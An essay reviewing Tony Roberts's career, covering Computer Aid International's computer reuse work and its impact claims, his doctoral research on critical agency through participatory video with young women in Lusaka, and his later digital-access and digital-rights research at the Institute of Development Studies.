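# Tony Roberts: from Computer Aid International to the Institute of Development Studies

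## Early career and the founding of Computer Aid International

Tony Roberts is a British practitioner and researcher who has worked with digital technology in developing countries since 1988. On his website's *About Me* page, Roberts describes himself as an Emeritus Fellow of the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute where he worked full time from 2016 to 2026. He now works as a freelance consultant. For most of the two decades before 2010, he ran development charities. The larger, Computer Aid International, refurbished computers that British organisations no longer wanted and shipped them to schools, hospitals and community groups abroad.

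Roberts's field is known as ICT4D, short for "information and communication technologies for development". The term covers both the use of computers, phones and networks to pursue development goals and the study of that use. Much of the field developed around the "digital divide", which Williams, Kahhat and colleagues (2008), in *Environmental, Social, and Economic Implications of Global Reuse and Recycling*, defined as the disparity in the adoption of such technology between the industrialised and industrialising worlds. Digital inclusion is the effort to close that gap by giving excluded people devices, connections and skills. Roberts later turned to research on digital rights, meaning human rights such as privacy and free expression as they apply online and to digital technology.

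Roberts, in his *Curriculum Vitae*, dates his main posts as follows. The entry for Computer Aid needs a correction, which comes below.

| Years | Post or study |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Volunteer computer trainer in Nicaragua's parliament |
| 1989–1997 | Co-founder and director, Coda International |
| 1990–1994 | Associate lecturer, University of East London |
| 1997–2010 | Founder and chief executive, Computer Aid International |
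| 2011–2015 | Doctorate, Royal Holloway, University of London |
| 2015–2016 | Research fellow, United Nations University, Macau |
| 2016–2026 | Research fellow, IDS |

Roberts went to Nicaragua to teach personal computing while he was an undergraduate in new technology and education at the University of East London. He then lectured at the university for four years while building up Coda International, which helped community-based organisations to run themselves better and grew to 20 staff on three continents and a turnover of £500,000. His own work in those years was mostly on digital literacy projects in Central America and later in Southern Africa. He was also a founding director of Bond, the network of British development organisations, and a founding trustee of the Restart Project, which encourages people to repair their electronics.

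### Founding dates and leadership

Computer Aid was founded in 1997. Companies House's *Company Overview for COMPUTERAID INTERNATIONAL* gives its incorporation date as 1 October 1997. Some published accounts give 1998 because the organisation became a registered charity only on 22 April 1998, according to Open Charities' *COMPUTERAID INTERNATIONAL*, and for some years its staff counted anniversaries from then. Volunteers prepared the first PCs for universities and hospitals in post-apartheid South Africa. As Roberts remembered it, senior managers at the London aid agencies thought the idea fanciful, although they used computers themselves at work and at home.

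His time as chief executive had a gap that his CV does not show. Lake (2007), in *Louise Richards joins Computer Aid international as CEO*, reported on 5 December 2007 that Louise Richards, a former head of the charity War on Want, had taken over the post and Roberts had become director of international development, a new role focused on field projects. Richards still signed the chief executive's review at the end of 2008. By May 2010, however, a press release preserved as RealWire's *Computer Aid International's CEO Speaks Out Against E-waste In Ghana* (2010) again called Roberts "founder and CEO". He most likely returned to the job in between, so "1997–2010" is the right span for his leadership, though he did not hold the same post throughout.

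### From a London office to a Kenyan classroom

The process began when a company replaced its desktops. Roberts recalled in ITPro's *Q&A* at the end of 2009 that asking for the old machines was easy in the early years, because firms were throwing them into skips. Later, firms had disposal contracts, and Computer Aid had to persuade them to change arrangements they considered settled. Donors in 2005 included British Airways, DHL, Shell and the British government's development department. They paid nothing and received proof that their data had been erased.

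Staff then wiped the hard drives. TechRadar's *Why reusing computers can be better than recycling*, an interview from about 2008, describes software that overwrote every sector to a standard certified by the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Technicians and trained volunteers in a north London workshop ran diagnostic tests, threw out defective parts and built working machines from the rest. About 2,000 of the roughly 3,000 computers received each month were good enough to send.

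Refurbishing a PC cost about £39, Roberts told Justin Richards in a 2006 interview for BCS, the British professional body for computing. Freight was extra, and its price depended on the size of the load, the destination and how regularly ships sailed there. It added £8 to £10 per machine in a full container, but shipping a single PC to Burkina Faso could cost upwards of £300. The charity therefore preferred to work through partners that could take between 225 and 500 computers at a time. APC, an international network of internet organisations to which Computer Aid belonged, reported in 2005 that the partners handled local distribution and support, charged recipients a fee that covered their costs, and kept a modest surplus. Each PC carried a one-year technical warranty.

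Computers for Schools Kenya, a Nairobi charity, was the partner Roberts cited most often. Before any computers arrived, its staff inspected the school, where the room had to be secure and safely wired. They trained teachers and technicians, installed the computers and returned to maintain them. By 2006 the charity had received almost 3,000 PCs. Much smaller projects had two or three computers in one room, some of them used to track the drug regimens of people with HIV.

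Machines that failed the tests in London went for recycling. In 2006 Roberts was sending that waste by lorry to Belgium or Germany, because he could not find an affordable plant in Britain that would keep all of it out of landfill.

Computer Aid was a charity that operated somewhat like a business, with handling fees as its main source of income (*Annual Report 2007/8*, 2008). Donors paid nothing, so the fees presumably came from the organisations that received the machines, or from their sponsors. In 2007/8, the charity shipped 28,712 computers and had an income of £1.6 million, with a surplus of £14,000.

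### Scale, and the lab in a container

The total number of computers Computer Aid had supplied rose from 50,000 in June 2005 to over 75,000 in 2006 and more than 140,000 by the end of 2008. Three-quarters of the computers went to Africa in 2006, and about 65 per cent went to educational institutions. Chile was the one large recipient outside Africa, with 13,000. The total passed 160,000 in May 2010 and reached 200,000 around 2012, across more than 100 countries.

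Roberts usually gives the figure as a quarter of a million. That is a fair total for the charity by 2015, when he used it in *Critical Practice and Critical Intent in ICT4D research* (Roberts, 2015), but his CV lists it beside the years 1997 to 2010. About 160,000 is more accurate for the years he led the charity.

Computer Aid's ordinary model could not reach schools without mains electricity. A lab of 25 standard PCs needed 25 solar panels, which Roberts told TechRadar was "out of the question". The charity therefore looked for equipment that used 90 per cent less power, so that one panel could run ten computers. It shortlisted small laptops and "thin clients", stripped-down terminals that rely on a shared server, and planned trials at three African universities. This work led to a solar-powered internet lab inside a used shipping container, which Computer Aid called the ZubaBox in its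 profile on Idealist, a volunteering website. Nichols reported in *Computer Aid logs on to solar to support African villages* that the charity had raised the money for eight.

The charity is now best known for its container labs rather than for shipping desktops in bulk. The labs are now called Solar Community Hubs and are developed with the computer maker Dell. The charity also runs a schools programme that, according to Computer Aid's *Our Work*, equips a classroom with 20 PCs, three teachers' laptops, a projector and a printer. It has offices in London, South Africa and Kenya, and also supplies schools and charities in Britain. A commercial partner refurbishes the equipment. The charity had six employees and an income of £2.2 million in the year to March 2025, compared with the 50 staff and £2 million that Roberts reports for his own time there. It moved about 5,600 pieces of equipment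 in 2021/22, a fifth of the number of computers it shipped in 2007/8.

### What the hours measure

Roberts liked to put the benefit in numbers, and the arithmetic is easy to follow. In 2005 he assumed that a refurbished PC would run for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for three years:

8 × 250 × 3 = 6,000 hours per PC

At 6,000 hours per machine, the 50,000 machines shipped by then gave 300 million hours of computer use. A year later, Roberts calculated that 6,000 hours would train 50 children if each needed 120 hours of teaching to become computer-literate. He told Justin Richards that this would enable them to get well-paid white-collar jobs "anywhere in Africa".

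The 6,000 hours are a maximum, reached only if a machine lasts three years and has electricity, a teacher and a pupil throughout every working day. The number of children trained depends just as heavily on the chosen course length. In the 2007/8 annual report, the same 6,000 hours train 60 children, which means the course had been shortened to 100 hours. The report also promises that every £1 donated will make one child computer-literate. This figure appears to come from the same calculation, since refurbishment and container freight together cost just under £50 per PC.

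None of these figures measures what happened in a classroom, how much pupils learned, or any effect on employment or income. Counting every hour as Computer Aid's contribution also assumes that the schools would otherwise have had no computers. That was probably true for some rural schools, but others might have been able to buy a cheap second-hand machine from a local trader. Williams and colleagues found starter systems on sale in developing countries for less than $100.

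The annual report includes some evidence on learning from Computers for Schools Kenya, which reported that digital content cut the time pupils took to grasp new material by 40 to 60 per cent and that pupils typically retained twice as much. These effects are very large, but the figures come from the organisation that distributed the computers, and the annual report gives no sample, test or comparison group, so they deserve little weight.

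Computer Aid seems to have kept using the old multiplier after Roberts left. Its *Annual Impact Report 21/22* (2022) claims that about 267,000 computers reached 14.5 million people. That is about 54 people per computer, close enough to 50 to suggest that the total was calculated rather than counted. The report also counts certificates earned, a much more informative measure, though the numbers are thousands of times smaller. It lists 1,849 certifications in ICDL, an international computer-skills qualification, and 3,258 assessments. ICDL is taken in modules, so one person can account for several of each.

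### "Twenty times better" than recycling

Roberts's environmental argument for reuse began with manufacturing. Unlike a fridge, a PC of the 2000s did most of its environmental damage before it was first switched on, because mining, component-making and assembly used so much energy. Roberts put the share at 75 per cent in 2007 and 80 per cent in 2009. Recycling recovers some metal and glass but destroys the finished components, wasting the energy used to make them, whereas reuse keeps the whole machine working for another three or four years. He concluded that reuse was 20 times better for the environment than recycling, and credited the finding to Eric Williams and Ruediger Kuehr of the United Nations University in Tokyo.

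United Nations University's *Study tallies environmental cost of computer boom* (2004) reports Williams as saying that reselling or upgrading a computer could save 5 to 20 times as much energy as recycling it. This supports the direction of the claim, but 20 is the top of the range, and the range covers only energy, not toxic metals, water or other environmental effects.

The top figure probably comes from Williams and Sasaki's (2003) *Energy analysis of end-of-life options for personal computers*. They calculated that reselling 10 per cent of discarded computers would reduce life-cycle energy use by 8.6 per cent, and upgrading the same share would reduce it by 5.2 per cent. One catalogue gives the saving from recycling as 43 per cent, which would contradict their conclusion that reuse is far more effective. This is almost certainly a misprint of 0.43 per cent, since 8.6 divided by 0.43 is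 exactly 20.

Roberts was more careful in writing than in interviews. His 2007 BCS article, *Don't recycle your old PCs*, quotes the researchers on "life cycle energy", as does the charity's annual report. In later interviews with TechRadar and ITPro, he left out the reference to energy, telling TechRadar that the research "empirically proves" reuse to be 20 times better for the environment.

Another difficulty is that reuse saves energy by making a new computer unnecessary. Roberts uses this argument in iTnews' *Why it's better to re-use than recycle*, a 2007 report of a web seminar, but he also says that his 90,000 PCs would provide half a billion hours of use that "otherwise wouldn't have been possible". Each PC can count fully towards only one of these benefits. If a school would have bought a new PC, the donated one saved the energy of making it but added few hours of access. If the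 school would have had no computer, the donated one added hours of access but did not reduce the number of computers made.

The saving also shrinks when an old desktop uses far more power than the laptop that might have replaced it. Even so, later work has not overturned the general case for reuse. André, Ljunggren and Nordelöf (2019) assessed second-hand laptops across a wider set of environmental effects and found them considerably less damaging than new ones.

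### Where the computers ended up

Refurbished PCs eventually become waste in the countries that receive them. Iza Kruszewska of Greenpeace raised this problem in the iTnews report and said reuse schemes could become a way to move toxic equipment out of Europe and into places with weaker rules. Roberts replied that Computer Aid was paying to build recycling capacity in the countries it supplied and would recycle 10,000 worn-out computers in Africa over the following twelve months. The charity helped Computers for Schools Kenya open a plant in Nairobi, which won an award from the Kenyan environment agency. Computer Aid's annual report does not give the number of machines the plant processed.

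Roberts also answered by separating his charity from the traders who exported junk under the label of reuse. In September 2008 Computer Aid launched a petition for stricter policing of the trade. APC published the charity's statement, which cited an estimate by Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, that only one in four of the second-hand PCs reaching Lagos worked. A researcher told Resource Recycling (2021) that a later inspection of used electronics entering a Nigerian port found about 70 per cent working and 30 per cent waste. The two figures cover different goods and years. Both describe the general trade, so neither is evidence against a charity that tested every machine before shipping it.

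Testing does not address Kruszewska's concern, which was about computers that had worked and then worn out. In 2006 Roberts had explained to Justin Richards that the glass tubes in old monitors could not be recycled safely at a profit anywhere, and that neither Africa nor Britain had a scheme to fund it. He expected the supply of such monitors to run out within two years. At the time, his charity was trucking its own rejects to Belgium because Britain had no good recycling plant, and sending its working machines to countries with even less capacity to recycle them. As a long-term remedy, Roberts argued in an article for the technology site Silicon that African governments should make manufacturers pay for recycling, as European law already made Dell, Nokia and others do.

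Williams, whom Roberts credited for his 20-fold figure, and colleagues set priorities closer to Greenpeace's. They held that the benefits of reuse far outweigh those of recycling, and that used computers help poorer buyers get online. But they judged informal recycling, in which people burn cables and strip circuit boards with acid, to be the most pressing harm. In Guiyu, a Chinese town that depended on this work, 80 per cent of the young children tested had blood lead above the American level of concern, against 38 per cent in a nearby textile town. They wrote that reducing this harm should take priority over saving manufacturing energy where the two aims conflict. They also doubted that export bans would solve the problem, since developing countries were producing more and more electronic waste of their own.

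### Second thoughts

Roberts has criticised his own work in public at least twice. Around 2012, after leaving Computer Aid and starting his doctorate, he contributed a reflection as its former chief executive to mark its 200,000th computer. "We made mistakes though," he wrote, which he blamed on an approach centred on the technology. He thought enthusiasm had outpaced sound development practice at Computer Aid, as it had in the village telecentres and the One Laptop per Child scheme that followed. He now believed success was "10% about technology and 90% about people processes".

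He reasoned that people who already have schooling, money and contacts benefit most from a free resource. Giving out an app or a computer without training the intended users may therefore widen the gap between them and everyone else. He also named people whom the field had neglected, including disabled users without adaptive software, and women and girls who could not get to a computer at a convenient time or place. He thought a well-run charity could address these problems by working through experienced local partners and investing in people's ability to use the machines for their own purposes. He added that Computer Aid had largely learned to do this.

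Roberts later made a deeper criticism in *Digital Inclusion as Anti-Politics* (2025), subtitled "a confession", which he posted on his website, Appropriating Technology, in June 2025. It grew out of a workshop at Salford University, where the organisers had asked him about blind spots in digital inclusion. He drew on the anthropologist James Ferguson, who described the development industry as an "anti-politics machine" that recasts poverty, a matter of power and resources, as a technical problem with a ready-made technical solution. Roberts suggested that digital inclusion may work in the same way, because supplying devices, connections and training sustains the belief that these will make society fairer and draws attention away from the causes of inequality. He counted himself "among the most guilty" of those involved.

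He argued that as long as the market allocates technology by ability to pay, the rich gain most from each new wave and the poorest gain least. He wrote that he had seen this happen with telecentres, school laptops, mobile phones and development apps, and that he expected it again from AI for development. As evidence he cited Britain, where inequality has grown and digital exclusion has persisted during decades of digital transformation.

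The British example shows that computers are not enough to make a country more equal, but not that inclusion projects distracted anyone from better remedies, which is Ferguson's main charge. Roberts gave no case in which one did. He wrote only that digital inclusion "may be" such a machine, and he was working on two digital inclusion projects at the time. His confession also does not flatly contradict what he had argued as chief executive. In 2006 he told Justin Richards that poor countries could not defeat poverty without computer skills, which does not mean that those skills would be enough.

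In July 2005, around the time of the Live 8 concerts against poverty, BBC crews filmed Computer Aid's work in London and Kenya. Roberts told APC that he expected the editors to cut the politics from his interviews and keep "the 'charity'".

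## Doctoral research on technology and agency at Royal Holloway

Roberts began his doctorate in 2011 to study the conditions under which technology contributes to development, partly because a number of projects had been disappointing during his years as a practitioner. He joined the ICT4D Centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, where Dorothea Kleine was his supervisor and Tim Unwin his adviser. Two fellow students, Sammia Poveda and Andrea Jiménez, later became his co-authors.

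His thesis, *Critical-Agency in ICT4D* (2015), is a case study of Asikana Network, a group of young women in Lusaka, Zambia, who worked or hoped to work in technology. The central question is whether members could use participatory video to enhance their critical agency. In participatory video, people without film training jointly make films about problems that matter to them. Roberts's working definition of critical agency was people's "ability to critique experienced inequality and act together to overcome it".

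### From Sen to Freire

Roberts took his idea of development from the economist Amartya Sen, who defined it as the expansion of people's real freedoms. Sen distinguishes what a person has achieved from what she is able to achieve. Someone fasting for religious reasons and someone too poor to buy food may be equally hungry, but only the first can decide to eat. Measures of income or nutrition miss that difference. Sen also valued agency, a person's ability to pursue the goals she cares about, even when they don't benefit her.

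People's goals depend partly on their circumstances. Sen observed that people who live with deprivation for long enough often lower their hopes to what seems attainable, which he called "adaptive preferences". Greater agency may not correct this. He and the economist Jean Drèze gave the example of son preference in Asia, where some parents abort female foetuses or neglect their daughters. If mothers share the preference, giving them more power will not protect girls, at least in the short run. Drèze and Sen concluded that women also need the freedom to question inherited norms, which they called critical agency.

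They did not define the term precisely or explain how anyone could acquire it. Roberts turned to the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire for a method. In Freire's approach, a facilitator starts with a practical problem in the group's lives and keeps asking why it exists, who benefits from it, and what the group could do about it. Freire called the intended result critical consciousness. People come to see that their situation is neither natural nor fixed, that others with their own interests helped create it, and that they can act to change it.

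Roberts thought Sen's account stopped too early. A woman may reject the idea that computing is for men without asking who gains from it or how families, churches, schools and employers pass it on. Roberts wanted the analysis to cover these "structural power interests", by which he mostly meant the advantages men secure by controlling such institutions. He also objected that Sen assesses development one individual at a time, although people can remove some constraints only by acting together. He acknowledged that Sen recognised social limits on freedom, but complained that Sen never systematically examined how those limits arise or how people might overcome them.

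Roberts's stricter standard builds part of the answer into its definition of "critical". He reserved the word for thought and discussion about power interests, so a participant who attributed the shortage of women in technology mainly to a lack of training places would have shown reflection, but not critical reflection. Roberts raised a similar problem with the Marxist idea of "false consciousness", asking who gets to decide which beliefs are authentic, but his own coding of the interviews required him to make similar judgements.

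### The workshops in Lusaka

Roberts had planned to work with women in Macha, a village in southern Zambia that he had visited seven times before the research began. A bitter local dispute over land and buildings made this impossible in 2012, and he studied Asikana instead. He had met two of its founders in 2011 at BongoHive, a technology hub in Lusaka, where they were the only women at an event with about fifty men. The founders later asked him to teach film-making to Asikana's members, most of whom were between 18 and 23. He proposed participatory video and asked permission to research it.

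He made four field visits between December 2011 and August 2013. Participants produced 50 films, and he transcribed 36 of them, along with three focus groups and 86 interviews with 58 people (37 women and 21 men). Asikana invited all of its roughly 100 members to take part, and all 21 volunteers got a place. The film total overstates the evidence about Asikana because 28 of the films, including 22 of those he transcribed, came from a pilot with women and men in Macha. The interviews are more useful for the main case because 43 of the 58 interviewees were in Lusaka.

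Each workshop lasted about five days. On the first day, women in groups of two or three interviewed one another about why so few women worked in technology, then edited the footage into a one-minute film with titles and a soundtrack. Everyone watched the results, discussed them and chose a theme for a longer film the next day. Roberts barred all facilitators, himself included, from touching a camera or an editing keyboard. The four second-hand cameras, four refurbished laptops and two tripods cost £800 in total. He left the equipment with Asikana. Only Asikana had the password to the YouTube channel where members published their films.

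The groups also drew "problem trees" to trace a difficulty to its causes. One group started with women's reluctance to take up challenging careers. They attributed it to tradition, religion and culture, then to what girls and boys learn as children, and finally to "the mindset that is in our society". This group stopped at ideas, but Roberts reports that Asikana members went on to identify men's interests behind such ideas, which his theory treats as the decisive explanation.

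### Filming the men

Once they were confident with the equipment, the women began interviewing men. Roberts had not planned this and had not come across it in earlier writing on participatory video. In a focus group, one member had pointed out that men own most technology companies and suggested asking the owners why they employed so few women. The women began with BongoHive members, some of whom hoped to become employers, and another team interviewed company bosses elsewhere in the city.

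Roberts later interviewed eleven of the men. Luke (all the names are pseudonyms) admitted he had not believed women could edit video. Daniel said that a question about what men could do to support women had made him think, and that he had probably changed his mind. Aaron went online to look up women's rights he knew little about.

The camera itself seems to have made a difference. The women said that men gave them serious, considered answers while the red recording light was flashing, which they were not used to getting without it. Roberts claimed only that seeing women make films and write software had changed some young men's opinion of what women could do. Opinions given so soon afterwards cannot show whether any of these men later hired more women.

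### Results and the six elements

Roberts concluded that participatory video had enhanced the women's critical agency, to varying degrees. Phylis, who usually kept her opinions to herself, said she had learned to speak her mind. Rosa made a film for her employer, a development agency, which showed it in 40 countries. Fortune and her team made a film about women in technology that won her an internship with a media company. Juliet began talking to her brother more about household roles because she did not want him to "make his wife a slave".

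New skills and confidence are worth having, but Roberts counts them as critical agency only if people also analyse an inequality and act against it. Juliet's conversations with her brother come closer to that than Rosa's success at work does.

Before the fieldwork, Roberts had identified six elements of critical agency in the literature: reflection, engagement, dialogue, intent, voice and action. He found too little evidence in his data to treat engagement as separate from dialogue, so he merged the two. He also added theory-building, because the women had worked out their own explanations of what held them back and what might change it.

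The final list was reflection, dialogue, theory-building, intent, voice and action, each with the word "critical" in front. The first three make up the critique, in which people think about an injustice, discuss whose interests it serves, and explain how it persists and how they might end it. The other three make up the agency, in which people commit themselves to change, speak out and act. Roberts did not think the six had to happen in that order, since acting can also strengthen someone's intent.

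Five of the original six elements appeared in the data, but this is weaker evidence for the list than it seems, because Roberts had used the list to write his interview and focus group questions. The loss of the sixth, engagement, is better evidence that his findings could contradict his expectations. Theory-building is a more doubtful discovery, since participants had been asked to build explanations in the problem trees. The list is therefore a reasonable description of what happened in these workshops, but it needs testing with groups whose facilitators have not organised the activities around it.

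### A matrix of intentions and practices

In *Critical Intent & Practice in ICT4D*, Roberts (2015) turned the thesis's framework into a tool for planning and assessing projects. He presented the tool at a conference in Sri Lanka in May 2015. He adapted it from a grid that Ineke Buskens, a researcher on gender and technology, had devised for classifying gender research. Roberts applied the grid to development projects instead, and extended it to inequalities of race, ethnicity, class and caste.

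One side of the matrix records what a project is trying to do about inequality.

| Intent | Aim | Example from Asikana |
|---|---|---|
| Conformist | Help people cope with unequal relations | Basic computer classes |
| Reformist | Change those relations, but not the power interests behind them | Media campaigning |
| Transformist | Change both the relations and the interests behind them | Women's rights app |

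The other side records how the project works. Techno-centric practice concentrates on tools and technical skills, comms-centric practice on communication and understanding, and human-centric practice on what people can learn from their own experience. These categories come from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who traced knowledge to human interests in controlling nature, understanding one another and escaping domination. Combining the three intentions with the three practices gives nine types of project. Roberts considers a project fully critical when it has transformist intent and the intended beneficiaries design and judge it themselves.

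In the thesis, Roberts describes Asikana's basic computer classes as conformist and techno-centric, because they helped women find work in a sector that discriminated against them without challenging the discrimination. The media campaigning was reformist and comms-centric. Asikana used local press coverage to argue that women could succeed in technology, which might change attitudes but did not challenge men's control of companies and households. Members also designed and programmed a mobile phone app about women's rights, which Roberts places among the transformist activities. Because the app is software, it fits most easily in the techno-centric category, so a project can centre on technology and still aim at structural change.

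One of Asikana's founders wondered whether the work made "any difference". She described teaching women to build apps, then going home to find a neighbour in tears because the neighbour's husband would not let her go to school. Roberts agreed that training was not enough, but he did not dismiss it. He argued that a woman with skills, an income and more confidence may be better able to challenge the way things are, so conformist work can form part of a transformist strategy. He drew on Sara Longwe, a Zambian activist and scholar, who argued that women's practical needs are hard to separate from their longer-term interest in ending male control.

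That concession makes the matrix more realistic but harder to apply. The same computer class could belong in different boxes depending on the wider programme and on whose intentions count. One member insisted that Asikana was a technology organisation and not a feminist one, although Roberts thought she might have said so partly to reassure him. Intentions are also a poor guide to results, since women can learn their rights from an app and still have husbands or employers who don't respect those rights.

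Roberts expected the matrix to capture only the simplest projects. He offered it as a way for staff and participants to discuss what they were trying to achieve, and it works better for that than for ranking projects by their effects. He also noticed that Buskens's categories allow only for change towards equality, whereas the World Bank's structural adjustment programmes transformed economies in a direction he opposed. His own version of the categories has the same limitation.

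### How far the evidence goes

Roberts taught the film-making, led many of the discussions and then interviewed the women about what they had gained. He had hoped that graduates of the early workshops would take over the teaching and leave him free to observe, but they needed more coaching than he expected. They passed on camera skills easily but found it much harder to lead a discussion about the causes of inequality. This suggests that the results depended heavily on Roberts, and that another organisation would not automatically achieve them by buying the same cameras.

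He replied that no researcher is neutral and that it is better to disclose one's commitments and examine their effects. He kept a diary, compared several kinds of data and discussed his findings with participants. The diary helped him correct himself at least once, when he realised he had been seeing the women as "victims of oppression" and overlooking what they had already achieved together. These are sensible safeguards against misreading the women's accounts, but they cannot show how participants would have answered an interviewer who had not taught them.

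The workshops were also short. Roberts had planned to follow one group for several months, but the women had housework, little free time and travel costs, and most could manage only about a week. He acknowledged that this limited both their technical skills and the depth of their analysis, and suggested that future projects consider paying fares and stipends. He held the follow-up interviews on the last day of filming or in the week after it, when enthusiasm was likely to be high, so they are better evidence of how the women felt about the workshops at the time than of any lasting effects.

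The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem for the central question, which was about video. Roberts interviewed some people who had not made films, but no similar group held the same discussions without cameras or used another method. Several women credited the group discussions with changing their thinking and did not mention the technology. Roberts accepted that critical reflection does not come from the equipment, but argued plausibly that replaying and editing footage supports it when the discussion is well designed. The interviews with men suggest that cameras can also affect whose questions get serious answers. But we cannot tell from the study how much less the women would have gained from five days of discussion alone.

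The film-makers had also chosen to join a women's group and a workshop about discrimination, so they were probably readier than most to question it. Roberts argued that a detailed case can produce ideas for others to test, and did not claim that his findings would hold statistically for other groups. This is a fair defence of the thesis as long as readers do not take its results as an estimate of what participatory video usually achieves.

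Some interviewees may have wanted to please Roberts. He considered this most carefully with the BongoHive men. He judged from their pauses and body language that they were thinking through unfamiliar questions, and he found them more credible because they admitted to earlier prejudice. He added that the interviews had opened a discussion about women's rights whether or not every answer was sincere. This supports his claim that the women started a conversation, but not his further claim that they changed men's minds, which rests on the men's own word.

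### From Macau to *Critical ICT4D*

After his year at the United Nations University in Macau, Roberts published *Critical agency and development* with Poveda (Poveda and Roberts, 2017), combining his doctoral case study from Zambia with hers from Brazil. They argued that ICT4D projects should help people tackle the causes of their disadvantage as well as meet their immediate need for equipment and skills.

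They went further in a draft, *Critical Agency in Development*, where they found it hard to imagine any situation in which uncritical agency would be preferable to critical agency. That is difficult to dispute in principle, but a project with a week of someone's time may have to choose between teaching her to edit video and discussing patriarchy. Roberts had faced this choice in Lusaka, and had given up some of the discussion because the women had asked for skills. Both organisations in the paper based their work on Freire's ideas, so the two cases show how such projects operate, but not whether they do better than ordinary computer training.

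Roberts returned to the subject in "Bringing Critical ICT4D from the Margin to the Centre", a chapter in *Critical ICT4D*, a collection edited by Akbari and Masiero (2025). The editors called for a change in how the field theorises, designs and researches its projects, and included authors from the "Majority World", a term for the countries where most people live. Roberts's title echoes *Feminist Theory: From Margin to Center* by the American writer bell hooks, who had once told Freire in person that his most famous book left out women.

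## Ten years at the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network

After his year in Macau, Roberts spent ten years at IDS, which does research and teaches postgraduate students. IDS is a charity with its own legal identity, although it is on the University of Sussex campus in Brighton, and Times Higher Education's *Sussex and Institute of Development Studies agree merger* (2026) notes that the two have often emphasised their independence. In November 2026 they agreed to take forward a proposal for IDS to merge with the university, which IDS said would secure a sustainable future for its work (*Sussex and IDS agree to take forward merger proposal*, 2026).

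Roberts worked in the institute's Digital and Technology cluster, where much of his work was commissioned research. He lists contracts with the Swiss, British, Australian, Swedish and American aid agencies, a review of 60 humanitarian innovation grants, and training for government staff in Tanzania and Tajikistan. He also developed two tools with colleagues, one for identifying what keeps people from using a technology and the other for assessing how much say they have in a project.

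### The five A's of technology access

Official statistics usually divide people into those who are online and those who are not. Under the International Telecommunication Union's definition, anyone who has used the internet once in three months counts as online, even if they used an employer's device. In *Digital Access is not Binary* (2019), Roberts and Kevin Hernandez, a colleague at IDS, argued that this division hides most of what stops people from using a digital service. They grouped the obstacles under five headings and applied these headings to Philippine projects that invited citizens to take part in government online.

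| Heading | What to find out | Example from the Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Is there a signal, and content in a usable language and format? | One village had no mobile coverage or mains electricity |
| Affordability | Can people spare the money and time? | Phone owners saved their data for messaging |
| Awareness | Do they know the service exists and what it could do for them? | Villagers had not heard of the scheme that paid for their bridge |
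| Ability | Can they operate it and use the information? | A villager thought computers were only for the educated |
| Agency | Do they believe that using it could change anything? | A village leader said it was easy to disregard "small people" |

Roberts's earlier version of the list had "accessibility" in place of "agency". Other scholars, including Hernandez, persuaded him that "availability" and "ability" already covered accessibility, and that the list neglected people's aspirations. The change brought the tool closer to his doctoral work on critical agency.

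The two researchers carried out the study in 2017, with ten interviews and five focus groups totalling 66 people. Two groups met in Manila, two in the town of Puerto Princesa, and one in a village of the Batak, an indigenous people. Only three of the villagers had mobile phones, and they had to hike across 11 bridges to reach a weak signal.

One of the projects, Check My Barangay, shows how the headings can be used. A barangay is the smallest unit of Philippine local government, and the project had an app and a website where residents could propose local spending and rank the options. Hardly anyone used the app. Most Filipinos could not afford a suitable phone or enough data, and those who had data kept it for other things. The organisers then rented a jeepney, a small bus, fitted it with a loudspeaker and drove it around the neighbourhood, which brought far more people into the budget meetings.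 The loudspeaker solved the awareness problem without requiring a phone, data or digital skills, but it could not by itself persuade people that officials would listen.

Roberts and Hernandez also used survey data from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, to describe "classes" of access. About 28 per cent of Filipinos did not use a mobile phone, 26 per cent used one only for calls and texts, and 46 per cent used one to go online. Four-fifths of that last group could afford only the slowest data plans, so only about 9 per cent of the population had anything faster. These figures are good evidence against simply dividing people into connected and unconnected, but they describe a single moment, so they do not support the further claim that the gap between the classes was widening.

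The evidence on agency is also weaker than it appears. The study was meant to prioritise people who were offline or barely connected, but only the Batak group was clearly made up of such people. The other groups included governance professionals, activists and local officials, and much of the testimony that poor Filipinos lacked confidence came from people like these, who were describing others. One focus group member, for example, remembered being asked, "Who am I to be monitoring these projects?"

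Another interviewee wondered why citizens should keep engaging with a government that did not respond. Someone who stays away for that reason may be confident and judge the government realistically. Roberts and Hernandez discussed the remark under affordability, as a poor use of people's time, but their definition of agency also includes the belief that those in power will not listen. Their agency heading therefore covers both people who doubt themselves, whom training may help, and people who rightly expect to be ignored, who need the government to respond.

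### The participation cube

The second tool deals with projects presented as participatory. The scholars Cooke and Kothari had complained that talk of participation often disguises token exercises that leave unequal power unchanged. Roberts and Jo Howard, a specialist in participatory research, offered a way to check for this in *Using the Participation Cube to Conduct Participation Analysis of Development Projects* (2025).

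The cube's three dimensions are who takes part, at which stages of the project, and with how much agency and power. It builds on an older "power cube" for analysing power in general. Research to Action's *Using the participation cube to conduct participation analyses* (2025) reports that applying the cube in Zambia showed that individual circumstances significantly affected participation within groups that had seemed homogeneous. An evaluator who recorded only that "women" or "young people" had taken part would have missed these differences.

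Roberts's own workshops in Lusaka show why the stages matter. Asikana's members had almost complete control over the filming and who could publish the films, but Roberts had proposed participatory video and he analysed the interviews afterwards. The cube records these stages separately, whereas a single score for participation would average them. Someone still has to judge how much power each group had at each stage, and project staff and participants may well disagree.

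### How the African Digital Rights Network operates

In 2020 Roberts set up the African Digital Rights Network (ADRN) with a £150,000 grant from the Global Challenges Research Fund, a British public fund. The network began in May with 20 activists, analysts and academics. The Institute of Development Studies' *African Digital Rights Network* describes a plan to start with reports on seven countries, then use them to choose themes for deeper research.

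The network has followed much the same routine since. Roberts writes a funding proposal, and members meet online to develop the research agenda. The editors commission authors, who may be members or outsiders, to write about individual countries. The editors then write an introduction that draws the findings together. For the first study, every author had to follow the same structure so that readers could compare countries. Roberts counts 100 online sessions over three years, including editorial meetings.

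His CV credits the network with the following grants.

| Dates | Funder | Amount | Roberts's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Global Challenges Research Fund | £150,000 | Principal investigator |
| 2021 | Omidyar Foundation | $40,000 | Principal investigator |
| 2022–2023 | Global Dialogue | $100,000 | Principal investigator |
| 2023–2024 | Ford Foundation | $600,000 | Principal investigator |
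| 2023–2025 | Open Society | $400,000 | Principal investigator |
| 2025–2029 | SARChI, a South African research chairs programme | £220,000 | Co-investigator |

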